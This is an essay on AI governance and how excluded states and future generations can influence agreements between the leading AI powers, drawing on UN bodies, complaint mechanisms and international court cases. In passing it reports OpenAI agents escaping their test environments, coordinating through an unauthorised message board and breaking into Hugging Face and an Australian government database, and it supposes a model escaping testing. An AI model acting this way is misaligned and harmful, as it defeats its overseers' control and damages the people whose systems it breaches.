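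Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented the bloc in the UN's talks on AI. When governments were designing a scientific panel on AI in 2025, the main dispute was over how much say they should have in it. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a bigger part in nominating its experts. He writes that rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

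The developing countries got little of this. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the panel, required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but gave governments no part in directing the panel's work. The bloc may have had more success on geographic representation. In an early draft from the United Nations (2025), the clause establishing a panel of forty experts did not mention regions, and a later United Nations draft added "balanced geographic representation". It is unclear who asked for the phrase, but developing countries had the most to gain from it.

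When the General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the bloc. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but nobody should take this for a compromise on its core priorities, above all help building AI capacity and a real part in AI negotiations.

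Oweke negotiated for one side, so his account of who was unreasonable needs some caution. But whoever was unreasonable, the outcome is puzzling, because the bloc had more than two-thirds of the Assembly's votes and could have passed any text it wanted. It presumably held back because rich countries would have ignored and refused to fund a panel they had voted against. A UN majority therefore gives a bloc less bargaining power than its votes suggest, even over a body the UN controls.

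### What a bloc loses when its members disagree

A bloc that works by consensus takes no position on subjects that divide its members. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements governments made at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026. The Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had been speaking for the whole bloc at the UN only five months earlier, so it evidently held a view it could not express on the others' behalf.

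Nobody should expect the bloc to raise the surveillance of Uyghurs while China joins its statements.

The release of model weights would probably divide the Group of 77 as well. Some members will want powerful models to be free to download, for good reasons. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A ministry in Accra that ran its services on a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Other members may be more afraid of the criminals who will download the same model and remove its safeguards. The group's 134 members might settle on a sentence about "balancing openness and security", which would be too vague for a negotiator in Washington to respond to.

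Members can also depart from their bloc's position. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, regretted that the United States had demanded a vote. Among the bloc's members, Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments, and Tunisia abstained. At least ten more members must have cast no vote, since 72 countries did not vote and only about 60 UN members are outside the bloc.

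Smaller groups that share a single concern take clearer positions. In climate talks, the Group of 77 includes both oil exporters and islands that the sea may cover. The islands formed their own alliance in 1990 and pressed to limit warming to 1.5°C, which the 2015 Paris Agreement includes as a goal to pursue. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Tuvalu, which belongs to the alliance but not to the Group of 77, openly clashed with China and India over whether to negotiate a new binding treaty. Several islands that belong to the Group of 77 sided with Tuvalu. On AI, countries that have no frontier developers but depend on foreign software could form a similar alliance. They would have fewer votes than the Group of 77, but their aims would be much clearer.

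### Forty experts who represent nobody

The bloc helped negotiate the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. More than 2,600 candidates responded to the UN's open call. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Secretary-General then proposed a single list of 40, which the Assembly could only accept or reject in full. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply.

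The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Eight members are from Africa, though none are from Kenya. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, because the resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

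Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve "in their personal capacities and not as representatives of any Government", according to the panel's preliminary report (2026), released on 1 July. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. If the Kenyan government told Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, the Ugandan member, what to include in the report on East Africa's behalf, she would break her promise by obeying. The panel therefore cannot represent states in the sense that matters for authorisation, and its founders intended this.

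A more generous view is that members resemble the people they come from and so notice things others would miss. The preliminary report offers some evidence for this. It mentions that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little written data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. A panel drawn only from California might have missed these problems. But members can know about a group's problems without answering to the group, and Ugandans cannot question or replace the Ugandan member.

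Governments aren't entirely convinced that panel members serve in a personal capacity either. Ukraine abstained on the appointments, saying the Russian expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues want each member to publish a declaration of interests, which had not happened when the panel released its report.

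They also question the panel's funding. The resolution gave the panel no new budget, so it depends on gifts, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. The report names the donors but not the amounts. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They are more troubled that the panel didn't explain how it chose its topics, since the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from hostility to the idea.

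An expert body comes closest to acting as a representative when it chooses its topics, because that choice decides whose problems get attention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but the UN didn't create one. The UN's climate panel goes further and has governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives them a say but slows its reports. Its assessments take six or seven years, and an AI report that took that long would be too outdated to be useful.

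### What the panel can tell an outsider

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, over one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. It also argued that countries differ less in their access to AI than in their influence over its development. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel repeated the often-cited figure of 118 countries outside the main governance talks, but that figure is two years out of date.

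The report makes no policy recommendations because the resolution forbids them. This limits its value to an excluded state. The panel may explain that companies mostly decide which test results governments see, but it may not recommend that Washington share its results with Nairobi.

The panel can still help. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel published a brief in September 2026 on how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Any government can read the brief, even one without a hotline to Washington. It came too late to serve as a warning, but it gives Kenya's diplomats a documented case to cite. However, the panel can only synthesise existing research. It has no power to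 inspect a model or demand a company's records, so it would probably never learn of an incident that both governments kept quiet.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments speak for themselves. The United Nations promised every country "a seat at the table of AI" on its web page for the first meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It counted delegations from 163 countries on 6 and 7 July 2026, so about 30 of its members were absent. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

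Six months of consultations had produced over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments of poor countries may know that their citizens need electricity and trained engineers before they need a threshold for dangerous models, but they may also underrate a risk their voters have not yet encountered. Either way, a state's delegate is not a perfect guide to what its people would want if they had seen the test results.

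The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. At the February vote, it had called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, and its delegate, Lovelace, had said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary, which came out on 8 September and which governments did not negotiate or adopt. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

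- AI holds great promise but needs capacity, not only access.
- Countries remain divided in infrastructure, skills and data.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would object to any of these, and none of them would change a clause in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The mandate of the Dialogue, the one forum open to every state, also excludes military AI. The Dialogue therefore may not discuss the most specific thing the two presidents have agreed on, the understanding from Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military decisions.

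Several participants in a discussion that Brookings held two weeks later judged the meeting more favorably, as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. The EJIL: Talk! post finds that the Dialogue might produce commitments on one theme, which is access for everyone to the technology and the ability to set conditions on it. That would be worth having, but it is different from having a say in how the leading powers manage the risks.

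### What the second session has to produce

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold negotiations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 text that promised both the panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether both continue.

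Common understandings would not be law, but diplomats could quote them because governments would have agreed on them. Reaching them will be difficult. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including everyone makes a universal process legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The Group of 77 faces the same problem with 134 members, and the Dialogue has 193, including the United States.

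### The demands of September 2026

Developing countries used the General Assembly's opening debate that September to ask for a greater say in AI governance. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier. At a Security Council session on 23 September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

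She could say this to the Council because her country holds one of its elected seats for two years. Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same meeting by invitation. Proposals made at the meeting partly overlapped with what excluded states need. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new threats.

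On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of Pax Silica, the supply-chain pact, but it has no right to a warning under the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced around the same time.

### China's organisation

China offers excluded countries an alternative. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts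 10 African and 12 Asian members. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw few high-level signatories, no Western ones and few African ones, and called it more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The criticism about Africa is too harsh, since African countries make up about a third of the founders, although most of the continent has not joined.

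Member governments at least chose to join, and each sends its own representative. The difficulty is that China, which proposed the organisation and houses its headquarters, is also one of the two parties to the agreements that outsiders most want to influence. Beijing could carry the organisation's members' concerns into talks with Washington, much as the United States briefed its NATO allies on the missile negotiations in the 1980s. So far neither government has said it will. Members that depend on Chinese models may also find it awkward to complain about them.

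Some countries are joining both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July. This may be the most practical policy available to a middle power, since it gets a hearing from both sides without having to trust either.

### What "Voice and Access" proposes

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), an Oxford white paper, examines ways to include the "Global AI Majority", its term for most of Africa, Latin America, and South and South-East Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe. It takes the worries of the leading AI states more seriously than Adan's 2023 essay on the case for including the global South. Many AI capabilities have both peaceful and dangerous uses, so those states have reasons to restrict access beyond protecting commercial secrets.

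The paper proposes three approaches. Interest alignment means finding arrangements that serve both leading AI states and everyone else. Participatory architecture means designing institutions so that the excluded countries take part in them. Safety assurance means trying to reconcile wider access with security, so that a leading state could share more without fearing misuse. The options for access range from building models at home to structured access, in which people use a model under the developer's conditions without receiving its weights.

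For the near term, the paper recommends better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. Only stronger regional bodies would directly give anyone a voice, and this recommendation fits the AU's experience well. With a dozen AI specialists, who would cost very little compared with a data centre, the AU Commission could brief each year's new chair, circulate drafts to the 55 capitals and keep track of what the previous chair had asked for.

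Safety assurance might also give outsiders something to trade. A country that could show it would keep a powerful model secure would have a stronger case for getting access to it, and perhaps for seeing the test results. The risk is that leading states set the standard of proof and keep raising it, which is how some non-consultative members of the Antarctic Treaty see their position. An independent assessor would help, but the paper was written when the United States still wanted to discuss such things.

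### Speaking to governments that need not listen

| Body | Who speaks for an outside state such as Kenya? | Are Washington and Beijing there? | What can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF constituency | A director whom its group elects | Yes, each with its own director | Loans, by weighted vote |
| AU in the G20 | The AU's chair for the year | Yes | Declarations, by consensus |
| Group of 77 | The chair country, or Kenya itself where it disagrees | China joins its statements | Only its own positions |
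| UN Scientific Panel | Nobody | Two experts from each country, serving personally | Reports without recommendations |
| Global Dialogue | Kenya | Yes, though American interest is slight | Nothing binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Each member, for itself | China only | Not yet clear |

In all of these bodies except the panel, speakers are authorised to represent the states they speak for. Kenya's delegate in Geneva has a better claim to speak for Kenya than any proxy could have. But those they address lack a reason to respond. Directors from small countries are heard at the IMF because the rules put them on the board, and an AI agreement between two powers has no such rule.

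Blocs have more influence where the parties need something from their members. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban fails if a few dozen governments don't enforce it, so those governments could ask to help draft it. A group of mineral exporters could also ask for incident warnings in exchange for minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and a large share of its tantalum, which electronics makers use in capacitors, and Pax Silica exists partly to secure supplies of such minerals. But each exporter would be tempted to make its own deal, as exporters usually are, and Kenya has few such minerals to sell.

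Countries without leverage can still draft the text they want the powers to use. The common understandings due in 2027 could include a definition of an AI incident and a deadline by which governments expect to be warned of one. Washington and Beijing could ignore both, but their own channel has no published definition. Officials who have to write one in a hurry after the next escape might well borrow text that other governments have already agreed on. This position would also be easier for the Group of 77 to hold than most others, because almost any government would like to receive warnings, though some will be less keen on a duty to send them.

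## Letting affected outsiders complain or sue

Proxies, observers and blocs try to influence an agreement while the parties are still making it. An outsider harmed afterwards may instead want standing, the right to bring a complaint or case before a particular body. Standing comes too late to change the terms, but parties who expect complaints may take more care to keep their promises.

Suppose an American company promises its government that it will test whether each new model can escape its test environment. It skips a test, the model escapes, and hospitals in Nairobi lose their patients' records. For a complaint or lawsuit to succeed, the hospitals would need a written standard that the company had breached, a way to trace the harm to that breach, access to the evidence, and a body whose authority the company or its government had accepted. People harmed by dams and roads can sometimes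 meet all four conditions.

### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, the first body of its kind at an international organisation. Its three members investigate complaints from people who say that a Bank project has harmed them. The board acted under pressure, after protests against the Sardar Sarovar dam in India had embarrassed the Bank and members of the US Congress had threatened to withhold money unless it accepted outside scrutiny.

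Complainants must argue that the Bank broke its own policies, for example on resettling families, and that this harmed them or probably will. The Panel does not judge the borrowing government.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | At least two people in the borrowing country, or someone acting for them, write to the Panel after first complaining to Bank staff |
| Registration | The Panel checks the basics and sends the request to the Bank's management |
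| First reply | Management has 21 working days to answer |
| Eligibility | The Panel usually visits the site, then recommends whether to investigate |
| Board decision | The Bank's board approves or refuses an investigation |
| Mediation | If both agree, the complainants and the borrower can first try to settle through the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service |
| Investigation | The Panel reports whether the Bank broke its policies and whether this caused harm |
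| Management response | Management proposes an action plan, and the board decides whether to approve it |

The Bank therefore has a duty to respond, but its board controls how the process begins and ends. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) identifies other limits. The Panel cannot recommend remedies, and it can check only under certain conditions whether management has carried out its plan. Borrowers don't have to tell local people that the Panel exists. Online searches for how to complain about a Bank project give different results depending on the wording. The task force still found that complainants and Bank staff generally regard the Panel's investigations as fair.

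Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, legal academics who were involved in setting up the Panel, write in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026) that it has received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries. Many complaints don't reach an investigation. Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* counted 128 requests by the 2018 anniversary, when the Panel was on its 36th investigation, a rate of about 28%. The Panel has received seven or eight requests a year since then, including eight in the 2025 financial year, of which it registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

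The results are mixed. Bradlow and Hunter count a road project in Uganda, which put women and children at risk, among the successes. The Bank cancelled its funding in 2015 after reports that road workers had sexually abused girls, and it later tightened its rules on such abuse. The Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* describes two cases with worse outcomes. In Bolivia, the Panel found that a road project caused harm because the Bank failed to follow its own policies, but the communities say they have received no redress. In Ecuador, the Panel declined to investigate a census project that, according to the centre, cost Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people their social benefits.

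The Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), has a separate complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which is easier to complain to, makes recommendations and can open cases itself. Bradlow and Hunter say the IFC ignored the office's finding against a coal-fired power station in India. Villagers there sued the IFC in the United States. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the IFC's claim to absolute immunity, but lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had mostly taken place in India.

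### One office instead of three

In June 2026 the boards of the World Bank Group decided to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the Ombudsman into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) says that the new mechanism's director general will report to the boards rather than to management, and that the three existing offices will keep operating under their current rules in the meantime. The Panel was still handling cases in August, when the board approved the Panel's recommendation on a complaint about a highway in India.

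The boards promise that the new rules will not be weaker, but nobody has written them yet. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) complains that campaigners saw the task force's final report only after the boards had approved the merger, and that it is still unclear whether the investigators will be independent. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted to keep a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. Worry about this merger is reasonable, because Hungary's ombudsman for future generations lost his office's strongest powers in another.

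### What an inspection panel for AI would need

The Panel applies the Bank's own policies, so it needs no treaty. This makes it an attractive template for the White House accord, whose other parties are companies. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. A panel could take complaints that a company had broken its own framework. Its members would need to see the test records and interview staff, as the Inspection Panel does at the Bank. The frameworks would also have to make specific promises, such as testing every model before release, because an inspector could hardly check a promise to take appropriate care.

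Harm from an AI model would be harder to trace than harm from a road. If criminals attack a hospital with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may have logs of what they asked it to do, but if they use a downloaded copy, there may be no record. The panel could avoid this problem by investigating broken promises whether or not anyone could prove harm.

An AI panel would also have to accept complaints from abroad. Under the resolution that founded the World Bank's Inspection Panel, complainants must be in the borrowing country, so a fishing village across the border from a Bank-funded dam can't file. An AI panel that copied this rule would exclude the people it was meant to help.

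AI companies' consent is probably the hardest condition to meet. The World Bank accepted its Inspection Panel because the governments that financed the Bank could insist on it. Large customers or investors could put similar pressure on AI companies, but they have less reason to do so on behalf of outsiders in Nairobi.

### Writing to the Aarhus committee

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to go to court over them. Its parties are the EU and more than 40 countries, nearly all in Europe and Central Asia. A compliance committee of nine people, who do not represent their governments, examines whether the parties comply with the convention. Environmental groups can nominate candidates, but the governments elect the members.

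Any member of the public can write to the committee and allege that a party has broken the Convention. The committee considers whether the complainant could have gone to a national court first, but complainants need not have suffered harm or live in the country they accuse. A German woman complained that Britain had not given Germans a proper chance to comment on Hinkley Point C, a planned nuclear power station. The committee agreed in 2017 that Britain had broken the Convention.

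Britain went on building the power station. The committee can only make findings and recommendations, which go to a meeting of all the parties. That meeting can issue a caution or suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, but it cannot impose fines.

Pressure from other governments can take years to work. In 2008 the campaign group ClientEarth complained to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee that EU law made it too hard for the public to challenge decisions by EU institutions. The committee upheld the complaint in 2017, but the EU blocked its endorsement at that year's meeting of the convention's member governments. The EU changed its law in 2021. A legal reform can still be worthwhile after 13 years, but a warning about a dangerous AI model would need a much faster response.

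The Aarhus model would suit an AI treaty with procedural duties, such as a deadline for warning other countries about an incident. A Kenyan could complain that the US government had missed the deadline without proving what harm the delay had caused. Governments would consent to such complaints by joining the treaty. The Aarhus Convention also entitles complainants to ask governments for documents, a right they would lack under most AI agreements. Governments can refuse on grounds that include national defence and commercial confidentiality. These exceptions would cover most reports on frontier models unless an AI treaty defined them more narrowly.

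### How The Gambia could sue Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Two years later The Gambia, in West Africa, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice for breaking the Genocide Convention. To bring the case, The Gambia did not need to show that any of the victims were Gambian.

Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue, and that the natural state to do so was Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees. But Bangladesh had joined the Convention with a reservation to Article IX, which lets one party take another to the court. Myanmar argued that the reservation blocked The Gambia too.

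In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice ruled by fifteen votes to one that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue over a breach without showing a special interest. All parties have a common interest in preventing genocide, so each owes its duties under the Convention to all the others. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties". The judges added that under a stricter rule often nobody could sue, since the victims of genocide are frequently citizens of the state that is killing them.

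Myanmar also argued that The Gambia was a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states that supported the case. The court unanimously rejected this objection because The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights under the treaty, and outside support did not change that. A small state can therefore bring a case that a bloc wants, provided it has a claim of its own.

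The court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2026 and found that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to the IIMM's *ICJ* page, it ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, allow the Rohingya to return safely and compensate them. Myanmar has two years to report on the return of the Rohingya and on compensation, and the court will settle the amount later. (The IIMM is the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there.)

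The evidence depended heavily on the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which gave both sides 40 detailed witness statements and nine analytical reports. The judges gave its work considerable weight. The court found that Myanmar had disobeyed its January 2020 order to preserve evidence. The IIMM could interview Rohingya who had reached other countries, but the evidence about a dangerous AI model would mostly be on its developer's servers. A similar body for AI would need a right to inspect those servers or help from employees willing to talk.

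The whole case took seven years, but the court issued its first order about ten weeks after The Gambia applied, telling Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued. A court that took ten weeks to act might stop a government from approving a planned release of model weights, but it could not help hospitals during a cyberattack.

### Only members can sue

The Gambia could sue Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) because both states had joined the Genocide Convention and neither had a reservation to Article IX, which gives the court jurisdiction over disputes under the treaty. Kenya could not sue in the same way under a treaty between the United States and China. Even if the two powers gave outsiders a right to warnings, as treaty law allows, Kenya could not enforce it at the ICJ unless both had also accepted the court's jurisdiction over such a claim. A treaty that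 any state could join would solve the problem if it contained a clause like Article IX and protected an interest common to all its members. Preventing engineered pandemics would surely be such an interest, but sharing semiconductor supplies probably would not.

The two powers are unlikely to accept such a clause. Both have reservations to Article IX, so no state could use the Gambian route to sue China over its treatment of the Uyghurs. Some states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in general, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

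### The climate opinion and duties owed to everyone

The UN General Assembly can also ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion. In 2023, at the urging of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, it asked what duties states have over climate change and what legal consequences they face for breaching those duties. The court replied in July 2025.

The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) extended the reasoning of the Gambian case to climate change. All states have a common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, so every state owes the rest a duty to prevent serious harm to the climate. This duty comes from customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Any state may therefore hold another responsible for breaking it, even if neither has joined a climate treaty. Only parties to a treaty can do so for duties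 that exist solely under that treaty.

A state that has suffered no injury can demand that the breach stop, that the responsible state guarantee not to repeat it, and that victims receive what they are owed, but unlike an injured state, it cannot claim compensation for itself.

Two other findings would help with AI. The court held that a state can be responsible for failing to properly regulate companies, which produce most emissions. By analogy, a government that let a developer release a dangerous model might have to answer for its own failure rather than for the company's conduct. The court also held that a state can be responsible for breaking a duty even if it causes no harm, but that a claim for compensation needs "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the loss. The hospitals in Nairobi would therefore have to show that the skipped test led to their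 lost records, but a government that only wanted the testing to resume would not need to prove that link.

The analogy may not hold, because the duty the court recognized concerns the environment and rests on decades of treaties and scientific reports. An engineered virus that crossed borders might be close enough to environmental damage, but a stolen database hardly would be. States may well owe each other duties about AI under more general rules, such as the old principle that they must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. No international court has yet said how that principle applies to AI models.

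The General Assembly had also asked about the consequences for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations", and the judges were more cautious on this question. They said that whether individuals can bring a claim depends on the particular duty, and that some treaties allow it. They recognised intergenerational equity, the idea that the living are trustees who must pass on decent living conditions, but treated it as a guide to interpreting other rules. It cannot replace those rules or go beyond them.

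The opinion gives people born in 2060 an argument but no right to sue. A government carrying out a climate duty must take their interests into account, and a proxy could cite the opinion if it didn't. But the voluntary AI agreements create few duties to which that argument could apply.

### Children who sued for the unborn

In *Oposa v. Factoran*, filed in 1990, Filipino children represented by their parents sued the environment secretary to make the government cancel its logging licences and stop issuing new ones. They relied on the right to a healthy environment in the Philippine constitution and said they were also acting for people not yet born. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey recount that the Supreme Court saw "no difficulty" in letting them sue "for the succeeding generations" as well as for themselves.

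The 1993 ruling settled less than its fame suggests. The children would themselves have lived with the loss of the forests, so the court could have heard their case without mentioning the unborn. The ruling also decided only that the case could go ahead, and it cancelled no licences. The judges sent the case back to a lower court, where it seems to have gone no further.

Its lasting effect was procedural. Since 2010, court rules in the Philippines have let any citizen bring an environmental case for others, including "generations yet unborn". These rules follow a practice from India, where courts let people sue on behalf of those too poor or powerless to do so themselves. Chile's Supreme Court went further in 1997 and struck down the approval of a $350 million logging project, reading the constitutional right to an unpolluted environment as protecting future people too. Gonzalez-Ricoy and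 Rey point out that such rulings are exceptions. Courts usually leave promises to future generations to the legislature, because cause and effect are hard to prove and judges are poorly placed to weigh the costs.

The great advantage of a suit like Oposa is that it does not need the government's consent, since a national court already has authority over the government. Children in Manila could ask their own courts to make the Philippine government regulate AI, if they found a constitutional right that applied. But the Philippines does not host the companies that train frontier models, and a Philippine court cannot give orders to the American or Chinese government.

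American federal courts are much stricter. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued over climate change, joined by the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 because it thought judges had no power to order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted, a national plan to cut emissions. A suit demanding a national plan for AI safety would probably fail for the same reason.

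### What voluntary and secret commitments lack

| Commitment | Written standard? | Evidence available to outsiders | Body that could hear a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Public text, but too vague to breach | None, because nobody tracks it | None |
| White House accord | Promises of controls and audits, mostly without detail | Whatever the companies choose to publish | No body of its own; American regulators and courts in some cases |
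| US–China incident channel | No published definition of an incident | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No agreed public wording | None | None |

A voluntary commitment can contain a clear standard, but it does not give the ICJ the consent it needs to hear a case. Governments could still create a complaints panel without a treaty, as the World Bank did, and publish its findings. None of the four commitments has such a panel.

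Secrecy is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can complain about a promise they have never heard of. If the United States and China signed a secret treaty on AI, even they could not rely on it at the ICJ, because the UN Charter bars parties from invoking a treaty there that is not registered with the UN. If the promise were published but the test results stayed secret, the hospitals in Nairobi would know that the company had agreed to test its model, but not that it had skipped the test.

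The White House accord leaves outsiders slightly better placed than they appear in the table. If a company breaks a public promise, the US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat the breach as deceiving customers. Only the commission can bring a case under the law against such deception, so the hospitals could send it a complaint but could not sue.

The hospitals might do better with an ordinary negligence claim in California, which would not depend on the accord. American procedure lets each side demand the other's internal documents, so the hospitals might get test records that no international body could obtain. But the judge could decide that the case belonged in Kenya, and the hospitals would have to prove that the skipped test led to their losses. People in 2060 could not make such a claim today, because they have not yet been harmed.

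Excluded governments have one route to the ICJ that does not require any state's consent. A majority in the General Assembly, where neither the US nor China has a veto, could request an advisory opinion on whether states must warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. The opinion would not bind either country, and the court can only state existing law, so it might find no specific duty. That would be a risk for Kenya, because the US and China could then cite the opinion as proof that they owed it nothing.

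## Drafting a proxy clause for a frontier AI agreement: a worked example

Suppose that two states, home to nearly every company that can train a frontier model, sign a five-year agreement that they can renew. Each state must stop anyone on its territory from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing, let the other inspect its data centres, and tell the other about dangerous AI incidents. The other 191 members of the UN and people not yet born have no part in the agreement.

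No government has signed anything like this. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has no cap and no inspections, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to limit the two governments' talks to a modest exchange of technical practices. But Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. After a crisis, negotiators might have only weeks to write an agreement and would probably start from an existing draft, so a clause for outsiders has a much better chance if that draft already includes it.

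### What the existing drafts do with outsiders

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does. Several models available in 2025 had already exceeded that limit, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the scheme and could veto any decision of its technical staff.

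Article I denies the chips to states that stay outside the agreement, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article X encourages members to help each other detect dangerous AI work in those states. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone in such a state was trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. The draft presumes that aim whenever a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation.

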